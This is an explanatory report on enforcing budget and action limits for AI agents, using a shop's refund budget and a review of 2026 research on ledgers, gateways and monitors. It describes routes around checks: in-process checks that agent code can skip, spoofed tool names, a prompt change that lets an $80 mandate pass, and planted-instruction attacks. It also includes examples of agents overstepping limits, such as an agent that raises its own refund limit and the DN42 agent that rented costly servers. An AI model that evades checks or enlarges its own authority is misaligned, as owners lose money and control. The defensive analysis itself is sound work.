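An agent with a large task often starts sub-agents to work on parts of it. Suppose the shop's agent has $500 for the day and starts four sub-agents with the same settings. Each sub-agent has a copy of the $500 allowance and counts only its own spending. Together the four can spend $2,000 without any of them exceeding its limit, or $2,500 if the first agent spends its allowance too. If each sub-agent starts four more in the same way, there are 21 agents that can spend $10,500 between them.

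A lock on each total does not help, because no two agents use the same total. Giving each sub-agent a signed credential that states its limit does not help either. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) discusses a protocol whose credentials carry a dollar ceiling that can only stay the same or fall as one agent passes authority to the next. A $500 credential proves that a sub-agent may spend up to that amount, but it does not include a running balance or show what the other sub-agents have already spent.

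The shop can repair this in two ways: it can divide the allowance among the sub-agents, or charge all of them to one account.

### Splitting the allowance

If the agent gives each of its four sub-agents $125, they can spend $500 in total. The agent then has to deduct that $500 from its own record. Otherwise, if it refunds another $90 itself, the day's total can reach $590.

Ye and Tan's rule for Agent Contracts, that the children's budgets may not add up to more than the parent's, leaves this gap unless something also counts what the parent spends. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) closes it by including the parent's own cost. For an agent *A* with budget *B*ₐ and own cost *c*ₐ, the rule is

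*c*ₐ + (sum of the budgets given to its children) ≤ *B*ₐ

The proof that this protects the whole tree starts with agents that have no children, which are assumed to stay within their budgets. Their parent's total cost is its own cost plus theirs, and the rule keeps that total within the parent's budget. The same step applies to the parent's parent, and so on up to the first agent. The proof therefore depends on something stopping each agent at its budget. If one sub-agent with $125 can spend $300, the guarantee fails for every agent above it.

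*L3M* (2026) implements this idea with loans. A parent lends a child part of its remaining allowance, and the harness refuses any loan larger than what the parent has left. When the child finishes, the loan returns to the parent.

Splitting a budget can leave one sub-agent short while others have money they don't need. A sub-agent with $125 can't pay two refunds of $90, even if the other three have paid nothing. The same problem occurred in Khan's experiment with the cap of 60, where a shared counter allowed one call and the split budget allowed none.

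Splitting a budget can also let agents spend more than the total if the program doesn't check the amounts. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a library that subtracts a child agent's share from its parent's budget when the parent hands it work. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative shares, so a parent with $500 that gave a child −$200 would end up with $700. The two budgets would still add up to $500, so a test that only compared the sum before and after would pass. The parent could then overspend by $200, because the child can't spend a negative amount to offset it.

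Version 0.0.4 requires every amount to be finite and non-negative. It also fixed another fault, which let an agent continue after its dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi does not report that anyone exploited either fault, and the paper's experiments concern customers' consent to changes, not budgets. Concordat also disables parallel tool calls, so each call by an agent starts from the state the previous one left. This prevents races within one agent, but not between agents that share an account.

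### Taking back an unused share

A parent that wants to reuse a child's leftover allowance has to know what the child spent. Zhu and Wang show how a correct split can still fail at this point. In their example, a parent may make two payments and gives one each to workers A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but no reply arrives.
3. After a while, the controlling program assumes that A has failed and returns A's payment to the parent.
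4. B receives that payment and makes it.
5. A's original request goes through.

The workers have made three payments when they were allowed only two. Each calculation was reasonable, but it was a mistake to treat silence as evidence that A had not paid.

Zhu and Wang therefore keep an amount charged for as long as the outcome is unknown. In their system, every part of the original allowance is always in exactly one of six states:

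available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money moving between agents is classed as in transit. When a worker sends a request, the amount reserved for it becomes quarantined. It becomes committed once a trustworthy receipt confirms the payment, or available again if there is proof that no payment happened. If neither arrives, the system marks the amount as forfeited, and nobody can spend it. In the example, A's payment would stay quarantined and B would have to stop after one payment.

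The system never exceeded the issued budget in Zhu and Wang's simulations of crashes, repeats and late payments. The guarantee holds only if every payment passes through a gateway that checks it. It also means that one lost reply may leave part of the shop's $500 unused for the day.

### Charging the whole lineage

The shop can keep the $500 in one account instead of splitting it, and charge every sub-agent's refunds to that account. Starting more sub-agents then doesn't increase the money available for refunds, and a sub-agent can pay two refunds of $90 as long as the others have left enough.

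To enforce a total across several agents, the program that keeps count has to know which agents belong together. *FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much data agents may extract, signs each sub-agent's authorization with the identity of the original task and counts everything the sub-agents extract in that task's ledger. Tests of its prototype used only sub-agents that a human had approved, so they don't show how well the method would work if an agent started hundreds on its own.

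Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a single budget for the owner's credential and all credentials derived from it. The budget, which refills continuously, limits how much authority agents hold and for how long. Over any period, agents can use at most what was in the budget at the start plus what was refilled, unless the owner approves more. If a shop used this scheme for money, with a capacity of $500 and a refill of $500 a day, it could pay out up to $1,000 in the first 24 hours.

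The proposed scheme withdraws credentials when the budget runs out, but the withdrawal takes time to take effect. Agents can exceed the limit in the meantime, and requests already under way may still complete. The scheme has no prototype, so nobody has measured how long the delay would be. For refunds, a stricter method is possible. The refund tool can charge the account before each payment, so that no sub-agent is still authorized to pay after the money is gone.

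Sharing an account brings back the problem of concurrency, since all the sub-agents check the same total. They also need a connection to it. Zhu and Wang prove that if two groups of agents lose contact, an unassigned payment cannot stay available to both, because neither can find out whether the other has used it. Agents that must keep working through a network failure need their own shares, assigned in advance.

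One sub-agent can also use up a shared account and leave nothing for the rest. Mohammadi combined the two repairs to limit this. The simulated ledger checked each action against the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the whole company, and refused any action that would exceed one of them. When one workflow misbehaved, capping it at 60 percent of the company's budget raised the share of work that a workflow behaving normally could complete from 48 to 89 percent.

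When the account enforces a shared total of $500, the individual limits can add up to more than that. The shop could allow each of its four sub-agents $200, so that some can refund more than others on a given day, and the account still rejects any refund that would take their combined total past $500.

If the shop counts refunds against the task that started them, a customer who opens two complaints may start two tasks, each with its own $500 limit. To limit what it loses in a day, the shop has to set one daily total for the account that pays the refunds and count every task's refunds against it.

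## What happens when an action bypasses the check or the limit can be changed?

A single daily total for the payment account can keep the shop's refunds to $500 only if every refund goes through the check and nobody changes the figure. Suppose a nightly script bypasses the check by paying refunds with its own copy of the payment key. The shop can lose any amount through that script, and a stricter check in the agent's refund tool won't reduce the loss. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) states the general proposition that if any reachable path to a protected effect avoids the check, the system does not protect that effect, however well the checked path works.

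The proposition is about effects because different tools can have the same effect. An agent can send a customer list to an outsider by email, through a browser or with a shell command. The shop can lose $90 through a refund, a voucher or a corrected invoice, so a check on only the refund tool leaves two other ways to lose it.

### Routes that avoid the check

A developer can open a new route by connecting a tool. If the payment company releases a tool for account credits and the shop adds it, the agent can pay customers without using the refund tool. Zheng and Yang list other routes that a deployment should cover: alternative names for a tool, direct use of a service's programming library, browser automation, shell commands, remote agents and recovery procedures.

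The fix is to refuse anything that nobody has classified. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate that rejects any destination or field missing from its policy. If tools can run only through such a gate, a new tool can't run until somebody decides which limits apply to it.

A tool's name doesn't guarantee where a call will go. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) built a testbed for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's protocol for purchases by AI agents. In one of their attack scenarios, a competitor's server receives some of the shopping agent's requests by offering a tool with a name similar to the genuine tool's. To prevent this, the agent has to tie each tool name to the one server that may answer it.

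An agent that can run code may also get past a check that runs in the same process. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) points out that the agent's code then has the same privileges as the check, so it can skip the check, replace it or alter its answer. A model that only returns tool calls cannot do this, so a hook in the shop's harness is safe from this problem until the shop lets the agent run code there. After that, the check has to run in a separate process that the agent's code cannot change, and the agent's machine needs a network block on direct connections to the payment company. The block must also cover indirect routes, such as the software mirror that OpenAI's agents first used to get out in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

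Anyone with a credential that works without the gateway can bypass the gateway. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month. The agency had designed a chatbot to use Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and expected a bill under $100. Attackers took access keys from one of its servers and called Claude models directly, and Amazon charged the agency $14,000 for a single day. The keys gave full access to Bedrock, where all models were available by default, so the choice of Haiku limited only the chatbot's own calls.

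The agency could have restricted the credential to the model it needed and used short-lived credentials instead of permanent keys. For refunds, the shop can also give the payment company's key only to the gateway. Its agents would hold credentials that work only at the gateway, so a thief who took one would still face the $500 check. The shop also has to cancel the keys its agents used before, because anyone holding them could still issue refunds without going through the gateway.

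### Checks that fail open

A check that covers every route can still let everything through when part of it stops working. According to Lens' *Spending Controls*, a proxy on the company's agent platform compares spending with the budget before every model request, but allows the request if the budget service is temporarily unavailable. Lens gives availability as the reason. That choice is defensible for model calls, because a single call usually costs little and a short accounting fault would otherwise stop every agent in the company.

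While the budget service is down, however, the agent has no budget limit. If it is stuck in a loop that costs $10 a minute, it will spend $300 in half an hour, even if its budget is $100 a month. The loop may also have caused the outage by sending enough requests to overload the service. An attacker could overload it on purpose.

Son's gateway uses a language model to judge tool calls. It fails closed, so when that model is unavailable it refuses every tool call on the whole system, including harmless lookups. The shop can instead allow order lookups during an outage and block refunds, because a late refund is easier to put right than a wrongful one.

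For model calls, the shop could give the proxy a small allowance in advance, say $5, and deduct it from the budget immediately. During an outage, the proxy could allow calls until the $5 ran out, then refuse more. Short outages wouldn't interrupt calls, and total spending would stay within the budget because the $5 had already been deducted.

A system can also fail open when all its parts are running. Aviv and colleagues identify a high-risk threat in which two agents fail to agree on the AP2 extension when they connect, and the transaction continues without AP2's protections. A shopping agent should refuse to pay unless the other side confirms that it will use the protocol.

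### The DN42 bill

Sometimes an agent runs up charges in an account that the check doesn't cover. In May 2026, an agent rented servers from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and about a day later its operator's card was charged $6,531.30. The agent was trying to scan DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise the technologies that run the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand report by a participant in the network, and the operator's side is known mainly from chat messages in that report.

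The agent first appeared on 9 May, when it asked DN42's administrators to register it. Lan Tian reports that it said its user wanted an index of the network and that its instructions prevented it from writing code in git repositories. It also gave a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire. The administrators told it to follow the registration guide, and it replied that it could not write code in git repositories without the user's explicit permission.

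The agent then decided that it needed five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services, to scan at 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity in case something failed. According to InfoQ, the agent also applied its deployment template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole set of machines. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

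The operator had apparently declared no spending cap. InfoQ describes the agent's credential as having unrestricted rights to create resources and "no spend scope". The agent mentioned limits on code repositories and on the key's lifetime, and at first it followed the repository limit. The key's expiry would have been a weak substitute for a spending cap, because at $6,531 a day, a key that lasted a week would have allowed a bill of about $46,000.

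A cap on model tokens would not have counted the server charges, however low the operator set it, because AWS bills for servers separately from model calls. If each request to deploy the template cost ten cents in tokens, ten deployments would use $1 of the token budget, whatever the servers cost. The budgets in Lens's system count only model costs, and Lens states that they exclude infrastructure. In *AWS re:Invent*, Goldstuck quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that Amazon's Bedrock Gateway enforces a dollar budget "before a request ever gets to the model". That is early enough to stop a model call, but a request to create a server goes to a different service.

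An operator reading Lens's documentation could easily misunderstand what such a cap covers. The documentation describes the organization-level limit as covering total AI spending across all teams and agents, but further down it explains that the limit applies only to agents that Lens manages and that use its proxy. Providers bill other agents and desktop tools directly, so a company with a $5,000 limit could spend much more than that on AI without the proxy blocking any requests.

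To limit server costs, the operator could have put server creation behind a tool with a record of each machine's hourly price. The tool would set a maximum running time, deduct the full cost of that time from a budget before starting the machine, and shut the machine down when the time ran out. It would also give each deployment a fixed name and block a second deployment with the same name, so reusing a template would not create more servers.

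InfoQ argues that existing controls, such as a rule against large machines, would have blocked the request. That is probably right for the five servers, but those controls might not have prevented all of the cost. Lan Tian's post has sections titled "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", which suggests that people on the network tried to increase the cost. Even small servers can send a lot of data, so an operator would need a separate limit on outgoing traffic.

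The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might well have chosen a cheaper server, but with the same credential, nothing would have stopped it from renting five large ones.

### Measuring coverage

Son's gateway is part of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the gateway checked all 123 paths from agents to the system. Son later built a new test program that lists the paths and records how the system handles each one. The program found 59 paths, of which the gateway checked 43, and Son withdrew the claim.

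| Kind of path | Total | Checked | No check needed | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions available to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The ten paths that need no check only read harmless information or touch no protected resource. Excluding them, the gateway checks 43 of 49 paths, or 88 percent. That percentage is a poor measure of risk, because one unchecked path can be enough to get around a limit. The six unchecked system calls include calls that fetch data, store it and send messages. Son argues that agents inside the sandbox cannot make system calls, so these gaps should matter mainly for programs outside it. Enforcement then also depends on the sandbox, and a fault in it would expose all six calls to the agents inside.

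The recount also depends on a complete list of paths. Son's program can test only paths that somebody thought to include, and it covers only synchronous ones, in which the caller waits for the result. It tested the MCP tools with dry runs, in which the gateway returned a verdict but no tool ran. Those runs show that the gateway can evaluate each tool's calls, but they are weaker evidence that a live call cannot bypass it.

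The gateway would still make mistakes even if every call went through it. On 101 test calls that Son had labelled, it allowed 7 of the 37 dangerous ones and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. By default, it also allows a call, with a warning, if it classifies the call as dangerous with 70 to 90 percent confidence. A check that compares a refund with $100 doesn't depend on this kind of classification, so routes that bypass the check are the greater worry for the shop.

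Santos-Grueiro organizes coverage by kind of effect, in a table of seven families that include files, shell commands, network requests, code repositories and delegation to other agents. For each family, the table gives the entry point that leads to the gate, what the gate checks there, and a test for bypasses. The test for files is whether the system denies direct file operations or routes them through the gate. For network requests, it is whether a different client program still needs the same authorization. Some of the tests concern other weaknesses. For example, the test for repositories is whether somebody can reuse an approved change on another version of the code.

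The tests matter because the paper's main results would not show an action that bypassed the gate. In 400 programming episodes, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorized action getting through the gate, but the study counted actions only there. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the results apply only to paths that enter the gate.

Zheng and Yang deal with this by deliberately opening a path around the check. Their test suite simulates 32 kinds of fault in each of four business areas, or 128 combinations. With every protection in place, none of 2,560 simulated attacks had a harmful effect. When they removed the requirement that every path go through the check, 24 of the 128 combinations caused harm, although the signatures and permits on the normal path still worked. This control shows that the test suite can detect a bypass, so the earlier result of zero was not simply due to a failure to test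 for one.

The figure of 24 depends on which faults Zheng and Yang chose to simulate, so it doesn't measure how dangerous an open path is in practice. The attacks used no language model and affected only a simulated world. Zheng and Yang also founded ZAST.AI, which publishes the software. Still, the control is easy to copy.

The shop could first list every way money can reach a customer. For each one, it would use the agent's own credentials to try to send $1 to a test account while bypassing the check. Every attempt should fail. The shop would then deliberately open one route in a test copy of the system and confirm that the test detects it.

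The shop should also compare the payment company's list of refunds with the check's log. A refund missing from the log probably bypassed the check. This comparison finds the loss only after the money has moved, but it can reveal routes around the check that nobody thought to list.

### Limits that an agent can raise

Suppose every refund goes through the check, but the shop's agent also has a tool for editing account settings because the owner wanted it to update the opening hours. The daily refund limit is one of those settings. After $480 in refunds, the agent has another $90 to pay, so it raises the limit to $1,000 and pays. The check still runs on every refund and compares every total with the limit correctly. Nobody had to attack the agent, because it raised the limit simply to finish its task.

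Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof therefore has to cover the data the monitor reads. That data is the limit, the recorded total, the date the total resets and the list of accounts. An agent that can delete a refund from the record or open a second account can pay out more than $500 without changing the limit.

The agent's credential should let it read these values but not change them. Lens, for example, gives agents tools to check their own budgets, which does no harm by itself. Raising a limit should require a separate credential that the agent cannot reach. The agent can still ask for more money, and an employee can approve a stated amount for that day, but the approval has to happen somewhere the agent can't operate. If the agent can control the browser where the employee is logged in, it can approve its own request.

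Some spending limits rise without anyone requesting it. Albergotti (2026), in *AI makes mistakes, too*, describes returning from two weeks abroad to find that OpenAI had charged him almost $500, in charges of $5 that came more than 20 times on some days. An agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding application, had been reviewing the same data repeatedly. He had prepaid credit, which works as a cap if the agent has to stop when the money runs out, but his account bought more credit automatically, and he had never limited how often it could do so. A monthly limit on the total of automatic purchases would fix this, as would turning them off.

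Employees also need to change limits for good reasons, and approvals granted before a change can still be unused after it. Suppose an employee lowers the daily limit from $500 to $300 at noon, while a refund approved that morning is still waiting. In Zheng and Yang's design, each approval records the policy version in force when the system granted it. Immediately before the action, the last component compares that version with the current one and rejects the approval if the policy has changed.

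Their design also prevents a limit from growing as a request passes from one component to the next. A component can keep or reduce the authority it received, but any increase needs a separately signed grant. This protection depends on the first grant being correct. Zheng and Yang acknowledge that an attacker who controls a key for issuing grants can issue one that is too broad. A grant can also be too broad without a stolen key, if the user's limit changes before anyone signs the grant.

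### A $50 limit that becomes $80

AP2 protects a purchase with mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorized. If the user won't be present for the purchase, a trusted surface (a screen that no language model controls) first shows them a mandate with constraints, such as a maximum price, to approve and sign. The agent later signs a specific purchase within those constraints, and the merchant and the payment side verify the signatures and the constraints.

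Aviv and colleagues describe a user who asks a shopping agent for a camera costing at most $50. A sub-agent compares the proposed mandate with the user's request and raises a warning if the mandate's amount is higher. That rule exists only in the sub-agent's prompt. A new version of the prompt changes the rule so that the sub-agent should accept a higher amount if the circumstances seem to justify it.

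The merchant then claims that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and the sub-agent accepts the explanation. The trusted surface shows the $80 maximum as a margin for checkout. The user sees no warning and approves, and the merchant charges $80. Every signature is valid and the later checks all work, but they enforce a limit of $80.

The user saw the higher figure and agreed to it, but had relied on the sub-agent to warn of this difference, and the missing warning made the merchant's explanation more believable. The attack is also difficult to arrange, because the attacker must either influence the agent's software releases or find a deployment whose prompt has already changed in this way. Aviv and colleagues built their own testbed because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available, so their work shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

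They propose treating prompts like other software. Each prompt would have a version and a record of changes, and the agent would refuse to run one that nobody had approved. They would also move the warning rule from the prompt to a fixed policy outside the model. Text from the merchant could include a price but could never be grounds for raising the maximum. The trusted surface would display the exact maximum and reject any figure above the user's limit.

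The check at the trusted surface is the most valuable of these repairs because it would still work if another prompt changed. But the check needs the user's limit. If the shopping agent supplies it, the agent can give $80 instead of $50, and an $80 purchase will pass. The user should therefore enter the $50 limit directly on the trusted surface, where neither the agent nor the merchant can change it.

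## How is a limit enforced at the point of action?

Suppose the shop has stored its $500 limit where the agent can't change it and sends every refund through one check. The check still has to get the total right when refunds overlap, replies go missing or a program crashes halfway. It can do this through reservation and settlement, much as a hotel handles a guest's card.

### Reserve, execute, settle

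The check keeps a ledger, a small database with three figures for the payment account: the daily limit (*B*), the spending already settled (*S*), and the sum of the open reservations (*R*).

```
when a tool call arrives:
  p = principal, taken from the connection
  a = typed action, read from the call    (refuse if unrecognised)
  m = maximum cost of a                   (refuse if there is none)
  k = idempotency key for this action

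  in one atomic step:
    if k is already in the ledger: return its status
    if S + R + m > B: refuse
    R = R + m
    save k, p, a and m as "open"

  result = execute a with key k

  in one atomic step:
    if result confirms a cost c:   R = R - m, S = S + c, mark k "settled"
    if result proves no effect:    R = R - m, mark k "released"
    otherwise:                     mark k "unknown" (R still includes m)
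```

The principal is the agent, person or program on whose authority the call runs. The check identifies the principal from the connection, such as from the login credential, and ignores anything the model writes about who it is. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) explain in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that an agent that could choose its own identity could escape the stricter policy written for it. In the shop, the principal determines which maximum refund applies, while *B*, *S* and *R* belong to the account that all principals share.

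A typed action is a record with fixed fields, such as "refund, order 1182, 8,000 cents". The check refuses any call that it can't translate into a typed action. It should read the amount from the request that will go to the payment company, because a separate description of the refund could contain a different amount.

The maximum cost *m* of a refund is the amount refunded. For a model call or a rented server, *m* is the upper bound on the bill. If an action's cost has no upper bound, the operator has to impose one, for instance by setting a deadline, before the ledger can admit the action.

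A database transaction can make the comparison and the reservation one atomic step, which no other worker can interrupt. The program also has to save the reservation permanently before any money moves, so a crash can't erase it.

These steps keep the total within *B*. The ledger adds *m* only when *S* + *R* + *m* is at most *B*, and settlement replaces *m* with a cost *c* that is no larger, so *S* + *R* never exceeds *B*. Every refund that has reached a customer is either in *S* at its actual cost or still covered by a reservation in *R*, so the money paid out is at most *S* + *R*. The argument fails if an action can cost more than *m*, if the payment company pays twice for one key, or if some refunds bypass the ledger.

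### The three workers and the lost reply

In the earlier example, three workers each approved a $40 refund after the shop had paid $460, and the day ended at $580. With the ledger, the first worker finds 460 + 0 + 40 = 500 and gets its reservation, which raises *R* to 40. The next worker finds 460 + 40 + 40 = 540, and the ledger rejects its refund even if the first refund hasn't gone out yet. The ledger rejects the last worker's refund for the same reason, and the day ends at $500.

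The payment company may then decline the first refund, perhaps because the customer has closed the card. That frees $40 that could have gone to one of the other customers, so the shop may prefer to queue refused refunds for a while instead of rejecting them permanently.

Now suppose the shop has paid no refunds yet today and the agent requests one for $80. The ledger reserves $80, the refund tool sends the request with its idempotency key, and the payment company pays, but its reply gets lost. The tool sends the request again with the same key. The payment company recognizes the key and returns the original result without paying again. The tool then settles the refund, which leaves *S* at 80 and *R* at zero. Without a key, each retry would pay another $80, so three lost replies followed by three retries would cost the shop $320.

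If no reply arrives, the $80 stays in *R* and the shop has $420 left for the day. That is too cautious if the request never reached the payment company, so the tool can ask the company for the status of the key. A record of the payment confirms the refund, but a missing record doesn't prove that the request was lost, because it may still be in transit. The tool should release the $80 only once the payment company confirms that it will refuse that key from now on. *S* returns to zero at midnight, but *R* carries over because an unresolved refund may still go through on the new day.

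### Choosing an idempotency key

Every repeat of a refund request has to carry the same key, and repeats can start at several levels. A key created by the network library covers only that library's retries. A key based on the model's tool call also covers the harness's retries. But if the model responds to an error by writing a new call, that call gets a new key and the customer gets another $80 refund.

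Deriving the key from the business event, such as the complaint number and the damaged item, is safer. The order number alone is too broad, because a customer whose kettle and toaster both arrived broken is owed two refunds. If a second request has the same key but a different amount, the payment company should refuse it, since one of the two requests must be wrong. The shop also has to find out how long the company stores keys, because if it deletes them after a day, a retry on the second day would be processed as a new refund.

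Some services don't accept idempotency keys. With these services, the tool shouldn't retry a request whose outcome is unknown, and an employee has to find out what happened.

### A preliminary check is not a reservation

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that uses a more elaborate version of this procedure. The runtime is a program that runs agents and carries out their requests for files, code repositories, remote tools and model calls. It distinguishes a preliminary check, which rejects an operation that can't fit the budget but sets nothing aside, from a durable reservation, which records the operation's maximum use before it starts.

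All three of the shop's workers would pass a preliminary check at $460, because none of them has reserved anything, so only the reservation can admit a refund. The preliminary check is still useful for rejecting a hopeless request, such as a $300 refund when $40 remains, before an employee spends time reviewing it.

When the runtime reserves the budget, it also reserves any permission that the agent may use only once, so the agent can't use an employee's approval of one refund to issue two. Immediately before the operation, the runtime checks again that the agent's permissions are still valid, in case somebody withdrew one while the request was waiting.

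A crash can leave the runtime in one of three situations. If it never recorded an intention to act, it never sent the request. If it recorded the intention but can certify that it did not send the request, it releases the reservation. If it may have sent the request, it treats the outcome as unknown, charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement, and does not resend the request automatically. Like Zhu and Wang, Zhang does not treat a lack of confirmation as evidence that nothing happened.

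Zhang's runtime records the outcome of an outside action before it settles the budget. If the settlement then fails, perhaps because the disk is full, the customer still has the $80, because a database can undo its own unfinished changes but not the payment company's. Cancelling the reservation in response to the error would show $80 as available when it had already been paid out, so the runtime keeps the reservation open and deals with it during recovery.

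In a suite of 33 scripted tasks, the runtime allowed none of 119 unauthorized effects and wrongly refused none of 119 permitted ones. These are the author's own deterministic tests, so they show that the code follows the design in the cases covered but don't measure how often it would fail in use. The suite covers files, shell commands, repositories and remote tools, but not payments. The runtime's model budgets count one logical call even if the network layer retries it, and Zhang warns that the counters do not represent what the provider bills. A shop that wants a dollar limit on model calls would have to reserve money for every attempt.

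### Separate limits for the call, the session and the turns

The ledger so far enforces a single total, but operators usually need several limits. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), who build agents that test software security, explain in *Agentic Security* why one limit can't replace another. One scan that normally finished within an hour ran for six because a single tool kept investigating one parameter. A time limit on each call would have stopped it. But *n* calls that each stay within a limit of *b* minutes can still take *n* × *b* minutes together, so the session (one complete run of the task) needs its own limit. Neither limit caps the cost of the tokens used by the model in charge, so Noumi and colleagues also limit its number of turns.

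The shop also needs more than one limit. A limit of $150 per complaint would stop the agent from splitting a $400 refund into four $100 refunds, but by itself it would let the agent refund $150 at once, without the employee who is supposed to decide on larger claims. A $100 limit per refund would prevent that, but the agent could still spend all night looking up orders without refunding anyone, unless its turns were also limited. The $500 daily limit caps the total on a day with many complaints, even if the agent handles each one within its own limits.

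When an action counts toward several totals, the atomic step has to reserve the amount against all of them or none. Suppose a refund fits within the complaint's limit but exceeds the day's. If the program reserved the money against the complaint's limit and then rejected the refund because of the daily limit, less money would be available for that complaint even though the customer had received nothing.

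Noumi and colleagues give each tool call the smaller of its own time limit and the time left in the session, then add the time the call used to the session's total. This works when calls run one at a time, but if two calls to the same tool start together with 20 minutes left, each gets 20 minutes and the session can overrun by 20 minutes. Parallel calls need the reservation step here too.

They also derive a value for the time limit per call. They assume that most calls finish quickly but a few run almost forever, so that the chance of a call lasting longer than *x* minutes is (*x*₀/*x*)^α, where *x*₀ is the shortest possible time and a smaller α means more very long calls. Let a completed call be worth *v* and each minute cost *c*. Raising the limit slightly above *b* gains *v* times the chance that the call finishes just then, and costs *c* times the chance that it is still running. The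 gain and the cost balance at

*b* = α*v*/*c*

For example, if a completed call is worth 60 minutes of running time and α is 0.5, the best limit is 30 minutes. The formula's accuracy depends on how well the assumed distribution matches the tool's actual running times, so the operator should compare it with the recorded times.

Noumi and colleagues reserve five to ten percent of the session's budget so that if a task uses up the rest, there is still enough to report what was left undone. The shop could likewise reserve part of its model budget so the agent can finish recording a refund it has already paid.

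### A wrapper or gateway outside the agent's reach

The shop could run the procedure in a tool wrapper, which is code around a single tool, or in a gateway. Both receive the structured call, including its amount and order number, so either can carry out every step. A wrapper is quicker to build, but each new tool needs its own, and all the wrappers have to use the same ledger.

Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda built a proxy that keeps both the policy and the backend's credential away from the agent. The owner of a data source writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do there. An agent's developer can add a second policy, which can only narrow the first. If the shop's owner permits refunds up to $100, a developer could limit a new agent to $60 but couldn't raise its limit to $150. An agent whose request is refused receives a failure message that omits the policy's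 name and the reason.

The study tested the proxy on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. It ran 3,621 trials in total, using four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, a protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change took effect. With six rules in the prompt, 57.6 percent of trials failed, and adding the proxy reduced this to 0.2 percent. Groups of similar tasks varied in size, and weighting them equally gives a reduction of 41.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9.

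Most of those failures concerned data that the model should not have received. Forbidden changes, which are closer to an excessive refund, occurred in 8.1 percent of trials without rules in the prompt, in 5.5 percent with the rules, and in none with the proxy. The rules reduced exact disclosures in the agents' answers much more, from 27.5 to 3.7 percent.

Task completion also fell, from 79.1 to 60.9 percent, according to the model that judged the results. Part of this drop was intended, because 12 of the 71 tasks involved something that the policy denied or held for approval. Completion averaged 71.7 percent on the 54 tasks where the proxy altered a request or response, and 90.0 percent on the five that it let through unchanged. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure the proxy's effect alone.

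In another version of the experiment, a second model reviewed the agent's answers instead. It could remove a secret from an answer, but by then the tools had already run. In this comparison, which used only one model, 58.6 percent of trials failed with the reviewer and none failed with the proxy.

The study does not test a cumulative limit. Millstone and colleagues designed a check on totals but left it out of the released software. They say their production system has such a check, but they report no results from it. A cumulative limit matters because queries that are each permitted can together reveal hidden information. In one trial, an agent that was not allowed to see an email field used permitted queries to filter on it with different text fragments, and worked out part of the hidden information from the number of matching records.

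The released proxy can hold a call for approval but never sends it afterwards. For systems that send approved calls, the paper requires that the approval cover exactly the call that was held and that the system prevent duplicates. A refund waiting for an employee's approval therefore needs its idempotency key from the start, so that clicking "approve" twice produces only one payment.

### The operating system

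An agent that can run commands can act without any recognisable tool call. But to open a file, start another program or use the network, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a monitor that pauses each relevant system call, then allows or refuses it. Most decisions come from a fixed list of permissions or from earlier decisions in the same run. For the rest, a language model judges whether the call is necessary for the task and safe. An average task involved 28,167 decisions, and the model made about eight of them.

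Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of attacking a programming agent, such as planting an instruction in its task or giving it a tool with hidden behaviour. Their defence, AgentBouncer, reduced the share of the 340 attacks that succeeded from 99.41 percent to 10.59 percent. On tasks without an attack, the agent succeeded 72.94 percent of the time with AgentBouncer and 71.47 percent without it. AgentBouncer caused 0.25 percent of harmless tool calls to fail, and added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent per task.

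The paper also shows why the check has to come before the effect. One malicious tool checked a file as advertised but also secretly deleted a file of system passwords. AgentSentinel, an existing monitor that examines events after they happen, detected the harmful deletion and killed the process, but the password file was already gone. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the rest of the tool run, so the agent finished its task. Against AgentSentinel, 33.82 percent of attacks succeeded, and in 24 attacks the full damage occurred even though it had killed the process. Timing doesn't explain the whole difference between the two systems, because AgentSentinel also had less information about network requests.

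The operating system is nevertheless a poor place to enforce the shop's refund limits. At that level, a refund appears as an encrypted connection to the payment company, so AgentBouncer needs an additional proxy to read its contents. AgentBouncer also reuses its decision when an identical request is repeated. That is sensible for reading a file, but it can let the shop pay the same refund twice without a new decision.

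Attackers can also influence the model that makes the difficult decisions, because it reads the user's task and the agent's explanation of each call. Attacks that planted text in the task succeeded 14.12 percent of the time, compared with 7.06 percent for other attacks, although most of the successful ones involved actions that were not clearly harmful. When Joos and Pradel removed the model and refused everything outside the fixed list, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24 percent of its tasks.

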